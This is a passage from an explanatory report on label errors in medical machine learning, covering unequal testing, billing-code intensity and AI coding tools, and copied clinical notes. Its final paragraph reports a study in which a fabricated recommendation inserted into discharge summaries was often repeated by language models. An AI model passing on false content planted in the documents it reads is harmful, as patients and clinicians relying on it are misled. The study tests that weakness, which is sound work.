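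Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and the testing criteria didn't match those signs. For example, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. When the groups had identical features and risks, unequal testing produced no gap.

These results rule out the simplest version of the critics' argument, that any difference in testing spoils a model. But a gap of zero means only that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, and it could rank them badly in both. The simulations also made prediction easier than it is in practice, since the features determined exactly who was sick and every test was accurate.

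### Mistakes that nobody can foresee

Even purely random label errors leave a problem for individual patients. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, took five clinical datasets, treated their labels as correct, and randomly changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained some models directly on the altered labels and others with a correction called hedging, which adjusts the penalty for disagreeing with a label so that, averaged over the possible errors, it equals the penalty under the true labels.

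Hedging worked well on average. In a dataset of 20,334 patients used to predict death, with 40% of the positive labels changed, it cut a logistic regression model's true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%. The error rate was about the same with only 5% of the labels changed and no correction, which supports the view that robust training can compensate for random label noise.

The researchers also measured regret, their term for the share of patients for whom a prediction looks right against the recorded label but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right. Regret was 19.5% with or without hedging. The lack of difference is unsurprising because they prove that expected regret equals the probability that the label is wrong, and no training method changes the labels.

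Two other figures better show the danger to patients. Without hedging, the model was wrong but looked right for 17.3% of patients, and hedging reduced this to 5.8%. But because any negative label might hide a missed case, 69.5% of patients had a label that could have been wrong. This share was still 52.2% when the researchers had changed only 5% of the positive labels. Nagaraj and colleagues call the result a "lottery of mistakes", in which a developer may know how many labels are wrong but not which patients have them.

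One proposed method is to generate many plausible versions of the true labels, retrain the model on each, and withhold predictions that often come out wrong. This improved accuracy on the remaining patients, but the developer has to know the label error rates and how they vary, which is what the two sides dispute for diagnosis codes.

### When care is the right thing to predict

Defenders of recorded labels can reply that care is sometimes what a model should predict. A clinic estimating how many newly diagnosed patients it will treat next year should expect more of them among patients like B than among patients like A. An insurer forecasting its spending needs to predict the care people will receive, even if that care is unfairly distributed. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the cost label reasonable because the program was partly meant to save money, but it was a poor measure of who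 needed help.

A second reply is that patterns of care reflect things clinicians know that aren't recorded elsewhere. Agniel and colleagues object to calling these patterns "noise", because a test order at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience and her examination of the patient. They suggest that researchers who have insurance claims but no test results could guess which results were abnormal from how soon clinicians repeated the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that clinicians test sicker patients more often, and separately measures how much the testing pattern contributes to its model's predictions.

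This second reply is sound if the label doesn't depend on the same decisions and clinicians have already acted when the model makes its prediction. Agniel and colleagues' study of survival meets both conditions, but they warn that such a model might be useful only at the hospitals where it was developed and would need updating as practice changed.

The reply is much weaker if the model is supposed to prompt the clinician to act. If a sepsis alert relies on the doctor having ordered blood cultures, it mostly repeats what she already suspects. Jeong and colleagues cite a sepsis model that performed much worse when researchers evaluated it before treatment had begun. And the record of a patient like A, whom no doctor has examined, contains no clinical judgment for the model to learn from.

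Using the model can then make the next set of labels worse. If a clinic tests the patients with the highest scores, it will find more of the disease in patients like B and continue to miss it in patients like A. Chang and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, in which a model trained on unequal testing leads clinicians to keep testing unequally.

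## What billing codes record

A US hospital can earn more from a patient's stay by adding one diagnosis code to the bill. This gives hospitals an incentive to record some conditions more thoroughly than others, and the incentive can vary by year, hospital and insurer. Clinicians also enter codes to justify tests, and they often leave out conditions that are irrelevant to the visit. Where these practices differ between patients, so does the likelihood that a condition is recorded, as critics of recorded labels describe.

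### How a diagnosis raises a payment

For the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia, the main diagnosis puts the stay in a small family of payment groups, called diagnosis-related groups, and the secondary diagnoses decide which group in that family applies. US rules class some secondary diagnoses as complications or comorbidities, and a smaller number as major ones. Cheryl Ericson, who works for a company that advises hospitals on billing, writes in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective* that the two classes together cover about a quarter of the more than 73,000 codes. The physicians who review the classes look for conditions that would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients.

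Suppose the hospital's base rate is $7,000, and the insurer multiplies it by a weight for each group. With weights made up for illustration, the hospital could receive three different amounts for the woman's stay, depending on the group.

| Secondary diagnoses on the bill | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None that count | 0.7 | $4,900 |
| At least one complication or comorbidity | 0.9 | $6,300 |
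| At least one major complication or comorbidity | 1.3 | $9,100 |

A blood test on her second day showed a slightly low sodium level. Her doctor thought it harmless and wrote nothing about it, so under the coding guidelines the result gets no code. But many hospitals employ documentation specialists who check charts for such gaps. If a specialist asks about the result and the doctor adds "hyponatremia", the medical term for low sodium, the coder can add a code that counts as a complication. The payment then rises from $4,900 to $6,300, although her sodium level and treatment have not changed.

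The guidelines require a secondary diagnosis to have called for evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay or extra nursing. Ericson reads this strictly and would not ask a doctor about anemia based only on routine daily blood counts. She concedes that some consulting companies have pushed the boundaries.

One complication is enough to move a hospital stay into a higher payment group, and a second of the same class adds nothing, so the hospital gains little by coding a patient's low sodium when the bill already lists another complication. The same laboratory value may therefore be more likely to be coded in a patient who is otherwise well, or in one whose insurer pays by diagnosis group rather than by the day.

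Software now does much of the searching for billable diagnoses. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tool. Ambient listening software turns the conversation between clinician and patient into a note, which tends to be longer and more specific than one the clinician would have typed. Coding software then scans the notes, laboratory results and problem lists and proposes more billable diagnoses. In a survey of 43 nonprofit hospitals in the fall of 2024, 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient listening, and 45% were testing or had fully deployed autonomous coding. One vendor tells hospitals that its listening tool brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician each year.

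Coding intensity is how many diagnoses, and how severe, a provider codes for patients in a given state of health. It was rising before these tools arrived. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study that found hospitals billed more stays with major complications between 2012 and 2016 without a matching increase in the severity of disease. They also cite federal inspectors who found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

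Insurers can also gain from extra codes. Medicare pays the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious coded diagnoses, an arrangement called risk adjustment. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Medicare's payment advisory commission found that excessive coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. So a label built from insurance claims may capture chronic disease more completely in members of these plans than in equally sick people with other coverage.

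Payment may even affect an entry that looks like a physical measurement. In January 2023, Medicare began to tie its payment for hernia repairs to the size of the hernia. The share of hernias that surgeons in a Michigan registry recorded as smaller than 3 centimeters fell from 60% before the change to 49.3% after it, according to the University of Michigan's *Medicare reimbursement codes for hernia procedures have small impact on patients*. Telem, one of the researchers, calls the change in average size very minimal. The data come from one state, and surgeons may have begun to measure more carefully. Still, if a model were trained on these records to predict hernias of 3 centimeters or more, the share of patients labeled positive would rise from 40% before the change to 51% after it.

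### Codes for a disease that a doctor only suspects

Outside hospital stays, the more common problem may be that clinicians enter a code before confirming the diagnosis. Zelicha, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for error when relying on administrative data*, looked at hernia codes from primary care visits at the University of California, Los Angeles. Of 41,703 patients whose main diagnosis was a hernia, 28,555 had also had an abdominal scan. A program searched the radiologists' reports for mentions of a hernia, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. The scans confirmed a hernia in 10,234 patients, or 36%. The figure was 44% for hernias in the front wall of the abdomen, 34% in the diaphragm and 32% in the groin.

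Zelicha and colleagues think that clinicians code the diagnosis they suspect. If a doctor refers someone with groin pain for a possible hernia, the doctor gives the visit a hernia code, and the code stays in the record after a scan rules the hernia out. This practice breaks the national guidelines described earlier, under which coders should record the symptom instead. A developer who assumes that outpatient codes follow the guidelines would expect far fewer false entries.

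Some of the unconfirmed hernias were probably real. A doctor can often feel a groin hernia, and a radiologist who is looking for something else may not mention a small one. Patients who had scans may also have been the doubtful cases, since an obvious hernia may not need a scan. The PPV across all coded patients could therefore be well above 36%.

But suppose the code's PPV is 36%. PPV + NPV − 1 could then be at most 0.36. If the errors had no pattern, the formula for the measured AUROC would cap even a perfect hernia model at 0.68 when tested against the code. A model that scored 0.80 on that test would have to be predicting, at least in part, which patients make a doctor think of a hernia, but its developers couldn't tell that from the score alone.

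Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning*, found a more extreme mismatch in All of Us, a large US research database of volunteers' health records. They compared codes for Valley fever, a fungal infection found mainly in Arizona and California, with blood tests for it. In the records, 811 people had the code and 619 had a positive test, but only 24 had both. The researchers explain, much as those in the hernia study do, that clinicians enter a code when they order a test and don't correct it when the result comes back. A patient with a positive test may lack the code because the clinician billed for something else.

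Missing data probably explain much of why the overlap is only 24. The researchers counted anyone with the code or a positive test, even if the database lacked the other kind of evidence for that person. If a volunteer with the code had the blood test at a clinic that never sent its results, the code would look false.

The second comparison is more informative because the numbers are larger. Heart attack codes appeared for 14,875 people, and 23,598 had a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. There were 6,531 people with both. Women were 42% of those with the code but 56% of those with high troponin. By these counts, 36% of the men with high troponin had the code, compared with 21% of the women.

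Troponin also rises in other illnesses, so many of these people never had a heart attack. The difference may partly reflect which men and women get those illnesses. If doctors also miss or fail to record more heart attacks in women, a model trained on the code would rank women too low for the same reason it ranked patient A too low in the earlier example.

### Diseases without a code, and hospitals that differ

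Codes also miss conditions that a hospital's own tests have confirmed. Among 3,680 adults on a US stepdown unit, a ward between intensive and ordinary care, 219 had a code for a new blood clot in a vein. A clinician who reviewed the scan reports confirmed 87 of these clots (40%). The reports showed 158 new clots acquired in the hospital, so 71 (45%) had no code. Some of these errors occur because it can be hard to tell from the codes whether a clot developed during the stay or was present when the patient arrived.

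*Accuracy of efficient data methods to determine the incidence of hospital-acquired thrombosis* compared codes with the case notes of patients admitted to four UK hospitals in 2021. The codes identified 62% of hospital-acquired clots and 38% of major bleeds. Using lists that the hospitals' contracts require them to keep raised the figure for clots to 81%. A developer with access to such a list would have a better label for clots without changing the training method.

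Hospitals can leave chronic diseases off the bill when a patient comes in with something more urgent. In *Chronic Venous Disease and In-Hospital Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients*, which used the same Boston hospital dataset as the study of unequal testing, 1.9% of patients had a code for chronic vein disease. The researchers put the true frequency in the population at about ten times that.

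The sensitivity of billing codes can vary widely between hospitals, which makes low sensitivity harder for a developer to correct for. Researchers compared how often two children's hospitals with similar patients coded seven conditions defined by a blood test. They used 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and 24,639 to Stanford's children's hospital in California between 2018 and 2022.

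Stanford's patients were more likely to have a code for every condition. Their odds were 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) and 18.4 times as high for hyperkalemia (excess potassium), although the laboratory results differed much less. Across all the hospitals in the study, including Stanford's adult hospital, on average about 20% of the admissions in which a test showed a condition had a code for it, compared with about 2% of the other admissions.

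The rule against coding results that no clinician has commented on could explain why both hospitals miss mild cases, but not why they differ so much. The researchers suggest that differences in coding practices between Canada and the United States may contribute to the gap. The Toronto hospital also tested its patients less often, and differences in software or data preparation may matter too.

At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also had more codes, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.36. A model trained on Toronto's codes might therefore learn which wards' staff tend to record a diagnosis. A model trained on both hospitals' codes could treat admission to Stanford as a strong sign of high potassium.

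### The sudden rise in coded anemia

These studies compare places at one time. In 2026, US insurers published evidence that the meaning of a code had changed within a few years at the same hospitals. Wennberg and colleagues did the first analysis for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. They used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted a stay as complex if the hospital billed it at one of the higher severity levels.

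The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where complex billing grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The fast-growing hospitals overtook the others at the end of 2023.

The researchers then studied the use of one code in births, acute posthemorrhagic anemia, which is a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. This time they defined fast growth as a rise of at least 30% in the share of maternity admissions with the code. They used blood transfusions, which claims record reliably, as a check on how many women were seriously anemic.

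| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals, anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat, although the rate in the fast-growing hospitals rose by half from a low base. For every 1,000 admissions, these hospitals coded 83 more women as anemic and transfused about 4 more.

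Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the hospitals. A hospital whose share happened to be low in 2022 or high in 2025 was more likely to fall into the fast-growing group, so that group would tend to start low and end high even if coding had not changed. But chance can't explain all of it, because across all the hospitals together, the anemia code rose from 6.8% to 9.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions went from 1.0% to 1.1%.

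One insurer also audited charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers, where the anemia code had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The audit, which included the insurer's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anemia. This is the most direct evidence in the analysis because the audit compared the code with the patient's condition rather than with a treatment. But the evidence is limited, since Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts or the criteria, and the result covers one system that the insurer picked for its unusual growth.

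If the audited cases were typical, less than 4.7% of that system's maternity admissions in 2024 had a valid code. That could still be more than in 2022, when only 2.9% had the code, valid or not. The system may have started coding some anemic women it used to miss, along with far more who were not anemic by the insurer's criteria.

*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, estimated that more aggressive coding with the help of AI might account for $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide. In a second analysis, from September 2026, the association estimated that more intense coding had added $942 million to its member companies' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*).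 Extra secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this.

The September analysis also covered patients who had major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, codes for a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% in this group, and codes for an excess of acid in the body rose by 33%. Anemia codes also rose, without an increase in transfusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association observed that many such diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find.

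Neither analysis shows that AI caused the rise. Digital Health Insights pointed out that the March study did not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The insurers infer the link from timing, since coding rose as hospitals adopted the tools, and from the narrow set of diagnoses involved. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's head of clinical affairs, acknowledged that there may be "an element of correct coding" in the difference between similar hospitals. She thought it more likely that technology was helping hospitals upcode, which means billing for a more serious condition than the patient has. For a developer of medical models, whether the new codes are true matters more than what caused the rise.

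### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association answers that patients are sicker. The population is aging, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so those who remain in hospital need more care. As evidence it cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average weight of a hospital's payment groups, which depend on diagnosis codes. More intensive coding would raise it even if the patients had not changed, so the increase can't show whether patients are sicker. An aging population also doesn't explain why coded anemia tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

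A better reply is that hospitals used to code too little. LaPointe reported that vendors of coding software say their tools can correct years of under-documentation. In *Payer study* (2026), published by HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, Shawn Stack argues that many tools point out conditions that were already in the chart but poorly documented. The starting figures fit this reply, since the fast-growing hospitals coded anemia half as often as the others in 2022. If the others' 8% was about right, which nobody has shown, catching up would account for roughly half of the rise to 12.3%.

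The same article describes a study by Trilliant Health, which advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers. The study followed six health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes and found a shift toward higher-paid codes for office visits between 2018 and 2024. The researchers thought fraud was unlikely to explain the shift, but that past under-coding could. Visit codes record how demanding an appointment was, so the study has little bearing on whether disease labels became more accurate.

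Stack and Ericson both object to using transfusions as a test, and the hospitals have the stronger case here. Doctors monitor many women with postpartum anemia or give them iron, and reserve transfusion for those whose blood count falls below a certain level. If hospitals had simply begun to record milder cases, codes would have risen much faster than transfusions, as they did in the claims. The comparison suggests that severe anemia did not triple, but it can't distinguish women with mild anemia from women with none, which is necessary to judge whether the new codes are correct. Ericson adds that safety programs have made hospitals more alert to bleeding after birth, which may also have increased the number of codes. The insurer's audit answers this objection better, but it comes from a single hospital system.

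Insurers have made similar complaints about other diagnoses. According to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*, Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, said that at some hospitals people who arrive with a fever now "all have sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her remark is an anecdote told to investors. Testing it would require applying fixed clinical criteria to the same hospitals' charts over several years and comparing the results with the codes.

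All these parties have money at stake. Hospitals earn more when a stay counts as complex, vendors sell their software by promising that extra revenue, and insurers save money if they can refuse the codes. Ericson's employer also works on hospital billing. Two academics with less to gain take positions in between. Christopher Whaley, a health economist quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but others don't affect the patient's care. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota told a conference that the increases probably reflect a mix of more complex care and higher charges for the same care.

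Whaley's distinction matters for training because a mild anemia that doesn't change a woman's care can be a correct label for a model that predicts low red blood cell counts, but it would be a poor label for a model meant to warn a maternity ward about dangerous bleeding.

### What a model would learn from the anemia code

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 maternity admissions a year and its anemia codes rise from 400 in 2022 to 1,230 in 2025, as in the fast-growing group, while the women's health stays the same. One column below assumes that the hospitals' explanation accounts for the whole rise, and the other assumes that the insurers' explanation does.

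| | All the 2025 codes are right | Only the original 400 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Women with anemia each year | 1,230 | 400 |
| Share of them with a code in 2022 | 33% | 100% |
| Share of them with a code in 2025 | 100% | 100% |
| Share of 2025 codes that are right | 100% | 33% |

A model trained on the 2022 codes would learn to recognize the anemia that clinicians thought worth recording at the time, probably the more severe cases. Its average prediction would be about 4%. By 2025, three times as many women would have the code, so the model would seem to badly underestimate the risk even though the women's health had not changed. Its developers would probably retrain it.

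The retrained model would put more weight on findings that prompt the new codes, such as a slightly low hemoglobin value on a routine blood count. In the first column, this is an improvement, because the model now learns from anemic women who were previously labeled healthy. In the second, two thirds of the women it learns to classify as anemic do not have anemia. The hospital's claims and the model's score against them are the same in both cases. More claims would make the estimate of 12.3% more precise, but they wouldn't show which case is true.

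Combining hospitals adds another problem, because differences in their coding can reverse over time. In 2022, women at the fast-growing hospitals were half as likely to have the code as women elsewhere. By 2025 they were one and a half times as likely. A model that is given the hospital, or can infer it from how tests are recorded, would rank a woman at a fast-growing hospital below a similar woman elsewhere if trained on 2022 data, and above her if trained on 2025 data. Transfusion rates shifted in the same direction but much less, rising from 0.8% to 1.2% at the fast-growing hospitals while remaining at 1.1% elsewhere, so a real change in the patients could account for only a small part of the reversal.

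The error rates in billing codes vary between hospitals and over time. No single pair of error rates can account for how much the recorded frequency of anemia changed within three years, or for how much that of high potassium differs between Toronto and Stanford. The hernia and heart attack comparisons suggest that the rates also vary with what a doctor suspects and perhaps with the patient's sex. A developer who pools such data therefore cannot assume that the errors are random and will cancel out.

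Imperfect labels are easier to defend within a single hospital once its software is in steady use. A program that scans every chart by the same rule depends less on how attentive each doctor is, so it could make recording more consistent than before. Its false codes would also tend to fall on women whose blood counts are close to the cutoff. Menon and colleagues showed that errors concentrated among borderline cases can leave the ranking of patients unchanged, provided the other conditions of their proof hold.

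However, the program can find anemia only in women who had a blood test, and the hospital has less reason to add the code if another complication has already raised the payment. How much these limits matter is unknown because the published figures give shares of admissions, not error rates for different kinds of patient. Estimating those rates would require reviewing charts from each hospital from both before and after its coding changed, including charts of women without the code.

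## What copied notes record

Chart review can correct a billing code only if the chart's notes are accurate, and much of the text in hospital notes comes from earlier notes. Researchers at Penn Medicine, a US health system, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier notes about the same patient, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI study finds 50% of patient notes duplicated*. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some repetition is harmless, since a patient's surgical history doesn't change overnight, but a line about the day's treatment can be out of date by the next morning.

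### How and why clinicians copy

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at Oregon Health & Science University about two tools. Copy-paste copies a selected passage, such as a test result, into a new note. Copy-forward copies an entire earlier note, including its format, for the clinician to edit. With either tool, an outdated sentence stays in the record until someone changes it.

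Clinicians copy mainly to save time. One faculty member called the copying tools "a survival mechanism", and another reported copying more on busy days. Hospital staff also use copy-forward to keep a patient's story continuous when one team hands over to another. Copying a radiology report word for word avoids the mistakes doctors make when they retype or dictate it. Yet everyone interviewed said copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text.

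Clinicians who follow the same patients for years rely on copying, while those who mostly see new patients, as in emergency medicine, tend not to. One trainee had also worked in the Veterans Affairs health system, where the software made copy-paste awkward and had no copy-forward function. The interviewees were volunteers from one institution, so their answers can't show how common each habit is, but they suggest that the amount of outdated text depends on the specialty and the software as well as the patient.

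### How a true sentence becomes a wrong label

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, quote a line copied into an intensive care patient's note, "ScVO2 improved today and stopping dobutamine". ScvO2 is the oxygen level in blood returning to the heart, and dobutamine is a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The oxygen level had fallen since someone first wrote the line, and the patient was back on the drug.

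Suppose a doctor wrote the line on a Monday and colleagues copied it into the notes for the next two days. A program reads each day's note and extracts a label for the patient's state.

| Day | What happened | Line in the note | Extracted label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Oxygen level rose; doctors stopped the drug | New | Improving, off the drug | Improving, off the drug |
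| Tuesday | Oxygen level fell; doctors restarted the drug | Copied | Improving, off the drug | Worse, on the drug |
| Wednesday | Oxygen level stayed low | Copied | Improving, off the drug | Worse, on the drug |
| Thursday | Oxygen level stayed low | Rewritten | Worse, on the drug | Worse, on the drug |

A model trained on Tuesday's label would learn to associate a falling oxygen level with improvement. Thursday's label is correct, but it makes the decline appear to begin two days late. If developers tested a warning system against these labels, an alert on Wednesday would count as a day early even though it came a day late.

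Another note in the same unit contained the line "No new imaging", copied from two days before. In the previous 24 hours, the patient had had two X-ray studies to check the position of a central line and a feeding tube. A label extracted from the note would wrongly indicate that the patient had no new imaging.

A developer can avoid both errors by taking the label from the radiology system or the medication record. Notes are most useful for labeling things recorded nowhere else, such as a doctor's opinion that a patient is improving. If a sentence giving that opinion was copied from an earlier note, the developer may have nothing to check it against.

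Copied text becomes wrong when the patient's situation changes, so the errors are concentrated on days with a change. Suppose a program extracts from 1,000 notes, one per patient, whether each patient is on a certain drug. The true answer has changed since the day before for 100 patients, and doctors leave the old sentence in place for 50 of them. If every other label is right, only 5% of all labels are wrong, but half of the labels for patients whose answer changed are wrong.

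| | True accuracy | Agreement with the extracted labels |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 100% | 95% |
| A model that always repeats yesterday's true answer | 90% | 95% |

The second model, which repeats yesterday's answer, misses every change but gets the same test score as a perfect model. If doctors had left the old sentence in place for 60 of the 100 patients, it would score 96% and the perfect model 94%. This kind of patient-dependent noise is damaging because hospitals want warning systems precisely for the days when a patient's condition changes.

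### Repeated findings and overlapping test sets

Copying can also make one observation look like many. Suppose doctors suspect heart failure in two patients on the first day of a ten-day stay and rule it out the next morning. One patient's doctor writes a fresh note each day and mentions the suspicion only in the first. The other patient's doctor copies the first note forward each day, so the suspicion appears in all ten. A method that counts mentions, such as PheNorm, would score the second patient as much more likely to have heart failure. Adjusting for the number of notes doesn't help, since both patients have ten. Requiring mentions on two separate dates doesn't help either, because the copied note repeats the first day's judgment under a new date.

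Repetition weakens the argument that random errors average out. If 10,000 labels consist of ten copies each of 1,000 observations, their average is only as precise as an average of 1,000 labels. Its random error is about three times what a developer would expect if they assumed all 10,000 were independent. Copies of a wrong sentence also match one another, so a training method that looks for labels that don't fit the rest may miss them.

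Copied notes can also inflate test scores if developers split notes at random between training and testing. Monday's note may go into the training set and Tuesday's near-copy into the test set, where the model can score well by recognizing the text. If both labels came from the same outdated sentence, repeating the mistake also counts as a correct answer.

Developers can prevent most of this by keeping all of a patient's notes on one side of the split. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, the researchers instead split individual CT reports and removed exact duplicates. They acknowledge that removing duplicates changed what they were testing, because common phrases then appeared less often than in routine reports. Exact matching would also miss a copied report with one word changed.

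### The Oregon intensive care study

Grattan and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent study of errors in copied text, at the same Oregon university where Corby and colleagues did their interviews. They analyzed 60,127 daily notes that doctors wrote in a medical intensive care unit from 2017 to 2022. Epic's record software logs where each character in a note came from, so the researchers could measure copying directly instead of inferring it from similar wording.

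Residents, who are doctors in training, wrote most of the documentation, and their notes grew longer as they copied more.

| Residents' notes | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length, in characters | 9,196 | 11,092 |
| Copied text | 42% | 56% |
| Text from templates and automatic imports | 36% | 33% |
| Typed or dictated text | 18% | 9% |

The senior doctors' notes were much shorter, but the copied share did not change. On days when residents had more notes to write, they wrote longer ones, but the copied share barely rose (a correlation of 0.07). Workload may therefore explain less of the copying than the interviews suggest.

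One reviewer then checked the copied text in a random sample of 180 residents' notes from 2022. The researchers dropped seven notes because the patient had left the unit that day. For the other 173, the reviewer compared the copied text with laboratory results, radiology reports, medication records, orders and specialists' recommendations from the 24 hours before the note's final revision. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one.

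| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 (61%) | The plan leaves out an antibiotic that the doctors have ordered |
| Commission | 143 (28%) | The note has a drug on hold, but the patient is still receiving it |
| Temporal | 58 (11%) | The outdated line about dobutamine |

Temporal errors became more common as the share of copied text rose, but the correlation was weak (0.22). They were also slightly more common later in a patient's stay (0.15). Omissions and errors of commission were not correlated with the share of copied text or with time in the stay. If copying caused most of the 521 errors, the correlations would probably be stronger. However, every note in the sample contained copied text, so the researchers could not compare them with notes that had none.

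The categories also overlap. The reviewer classed "No new imaging" as an error of commission, though it was probably true when someone first wrote it, so the 58 temporal errors probably undercount outdated statements. Outdated text can also cause omissions, for example when a doctor copies yesterday's plan and doesn't add today's antibiotic. A program that assumed unmentioned drugs weren't given would then label the patient as not receiving the antibiotic.

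The study can't show whether copied text is less accurate than typed text, because the reviewer masked the typed and templated parts of each note. Some apparent omissions may have been mentioned in those parts. The study had only one reviewer, so it's unknown how often a second would have agreed. Grattan and colleagues think they undercounted errors overall, because some statements, such as a patient's complaints that morning, can't be checked against another record. They add that orders placed close to signing could have inflated the count.

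The study counts errors per note, so it doesn't directly give developers the share of copied statements that were wrong. A typical note in the sample had about 11,500 characters, 55% of them copied, which is roughly 1,000 words of copied text. Three errors in 1,000 words is compatible with most of the statements being right, which favors the defenders of recorded labels. But 86% of the errors were in the assessment and plan, where doctors write what they think is wrong and what they are doing about it, and where developers are especially likely to look for labels.

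An earlier study by Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, found fewer problems. They compared successive daily notes at two Seattle hospitals and found a median similarity of 66%. A physician reviewed 88 pairs of notes and judged that the copied text carried some clinical risk in 26% of them, usually minimal and never major. But the reviewer was rating danger to patients, and a sentence that is harmless to a patient whose doctors know the facts can still produce a wrong label. In one note, the plan included the words "will obtain MRI" although the results of that scan appeared elsewhere in the note. A program could extract either "scan pending" or "scan done", depending on which passage it used.

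### What happens to models

Most experiments on copied text remove it from a model's inputs and measure whether predictions get worse. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, tried two ways of removing repeated text from the notes in a public hospital database. Across four prediction tasks, removal usually did little harm and sometimes improved the results significantly. They also found that adding duplicate notes could turn a trained model's correct predictions into wrong ones.

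*Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2023) used about 4 million intensive care notes from two hospital systems in New York and Boston. Removing all repeated sentences cut the text by 41%. Language models adapted to the shortened notes classified patients' smoking status as well as before, or slightly better. The study predates the large models that hospitals now use.

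Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, did a similar test with newer models. Their program, TRACE, deletes template text and keeps only the first occurrence of each copied passage. It removed 47.3% of the text in the notes of a sample of 1,000 Stanford patients. Models trained on the shortened notes predicted heavy bleeding after birth with an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.747 for models trained on the originals. For readmission within 30 days, the AUROC was 0.803 with the shortened notes and 0.802 with the originals at Stanford, and 0.708 and 0.712 respectively in a Boston dataset.

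These labels came from outside the notes. The researchers defined heavy bleeding mainly by measured blood loss, and readmission by whether the patient came back to the hospital. Copied text could therefore add noise to the inputs without making the labels wrong. Notes can be very useful as inputs. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes a sepsis model that took 73% of its predictors from notes and reached an AUROC of 0.95, using expert-validated cases as labels.

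Cahoon and colleagues also tested how copied and templated text affects label extraction. They used a language model to extract 13 conditions from the notes of 276 liver transplant patients, then compared the results with doctors' chart reviews. They did the same for seven facts about 100 births. Removing the copied and templated text changed the average F1 score by less than 0.01 in both groups, so repeated text apparently does little to help or harm this kind of extraction.

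But each patient or birth had one answer for each item, and many of the items were lasting facts. If a patient has diabetes on Monday, a copied "diabetes" is still true on Thursday. The program didn't have to decide which day a finding belonged to, as it would with the dobutamine line. TRACE might help with that line by keeping it in Monday's note and deleting it from Tuesday's and Wednesday's, so those days would have no label instead of a wrong one. Cahoon and colleagues did not measure how accurately TRACE identifies copied text, because no reliable reference standard for it exists.

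Language models that extract labels may also accept false statements in notes too readily. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai inserted a single fabricated recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for esophageal bleeding, into real discharge summaries. The nine models they tested frequently repeated such advice, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). An outdated finding is probably harder to detect than bad advice, because it was once true of the same patient.

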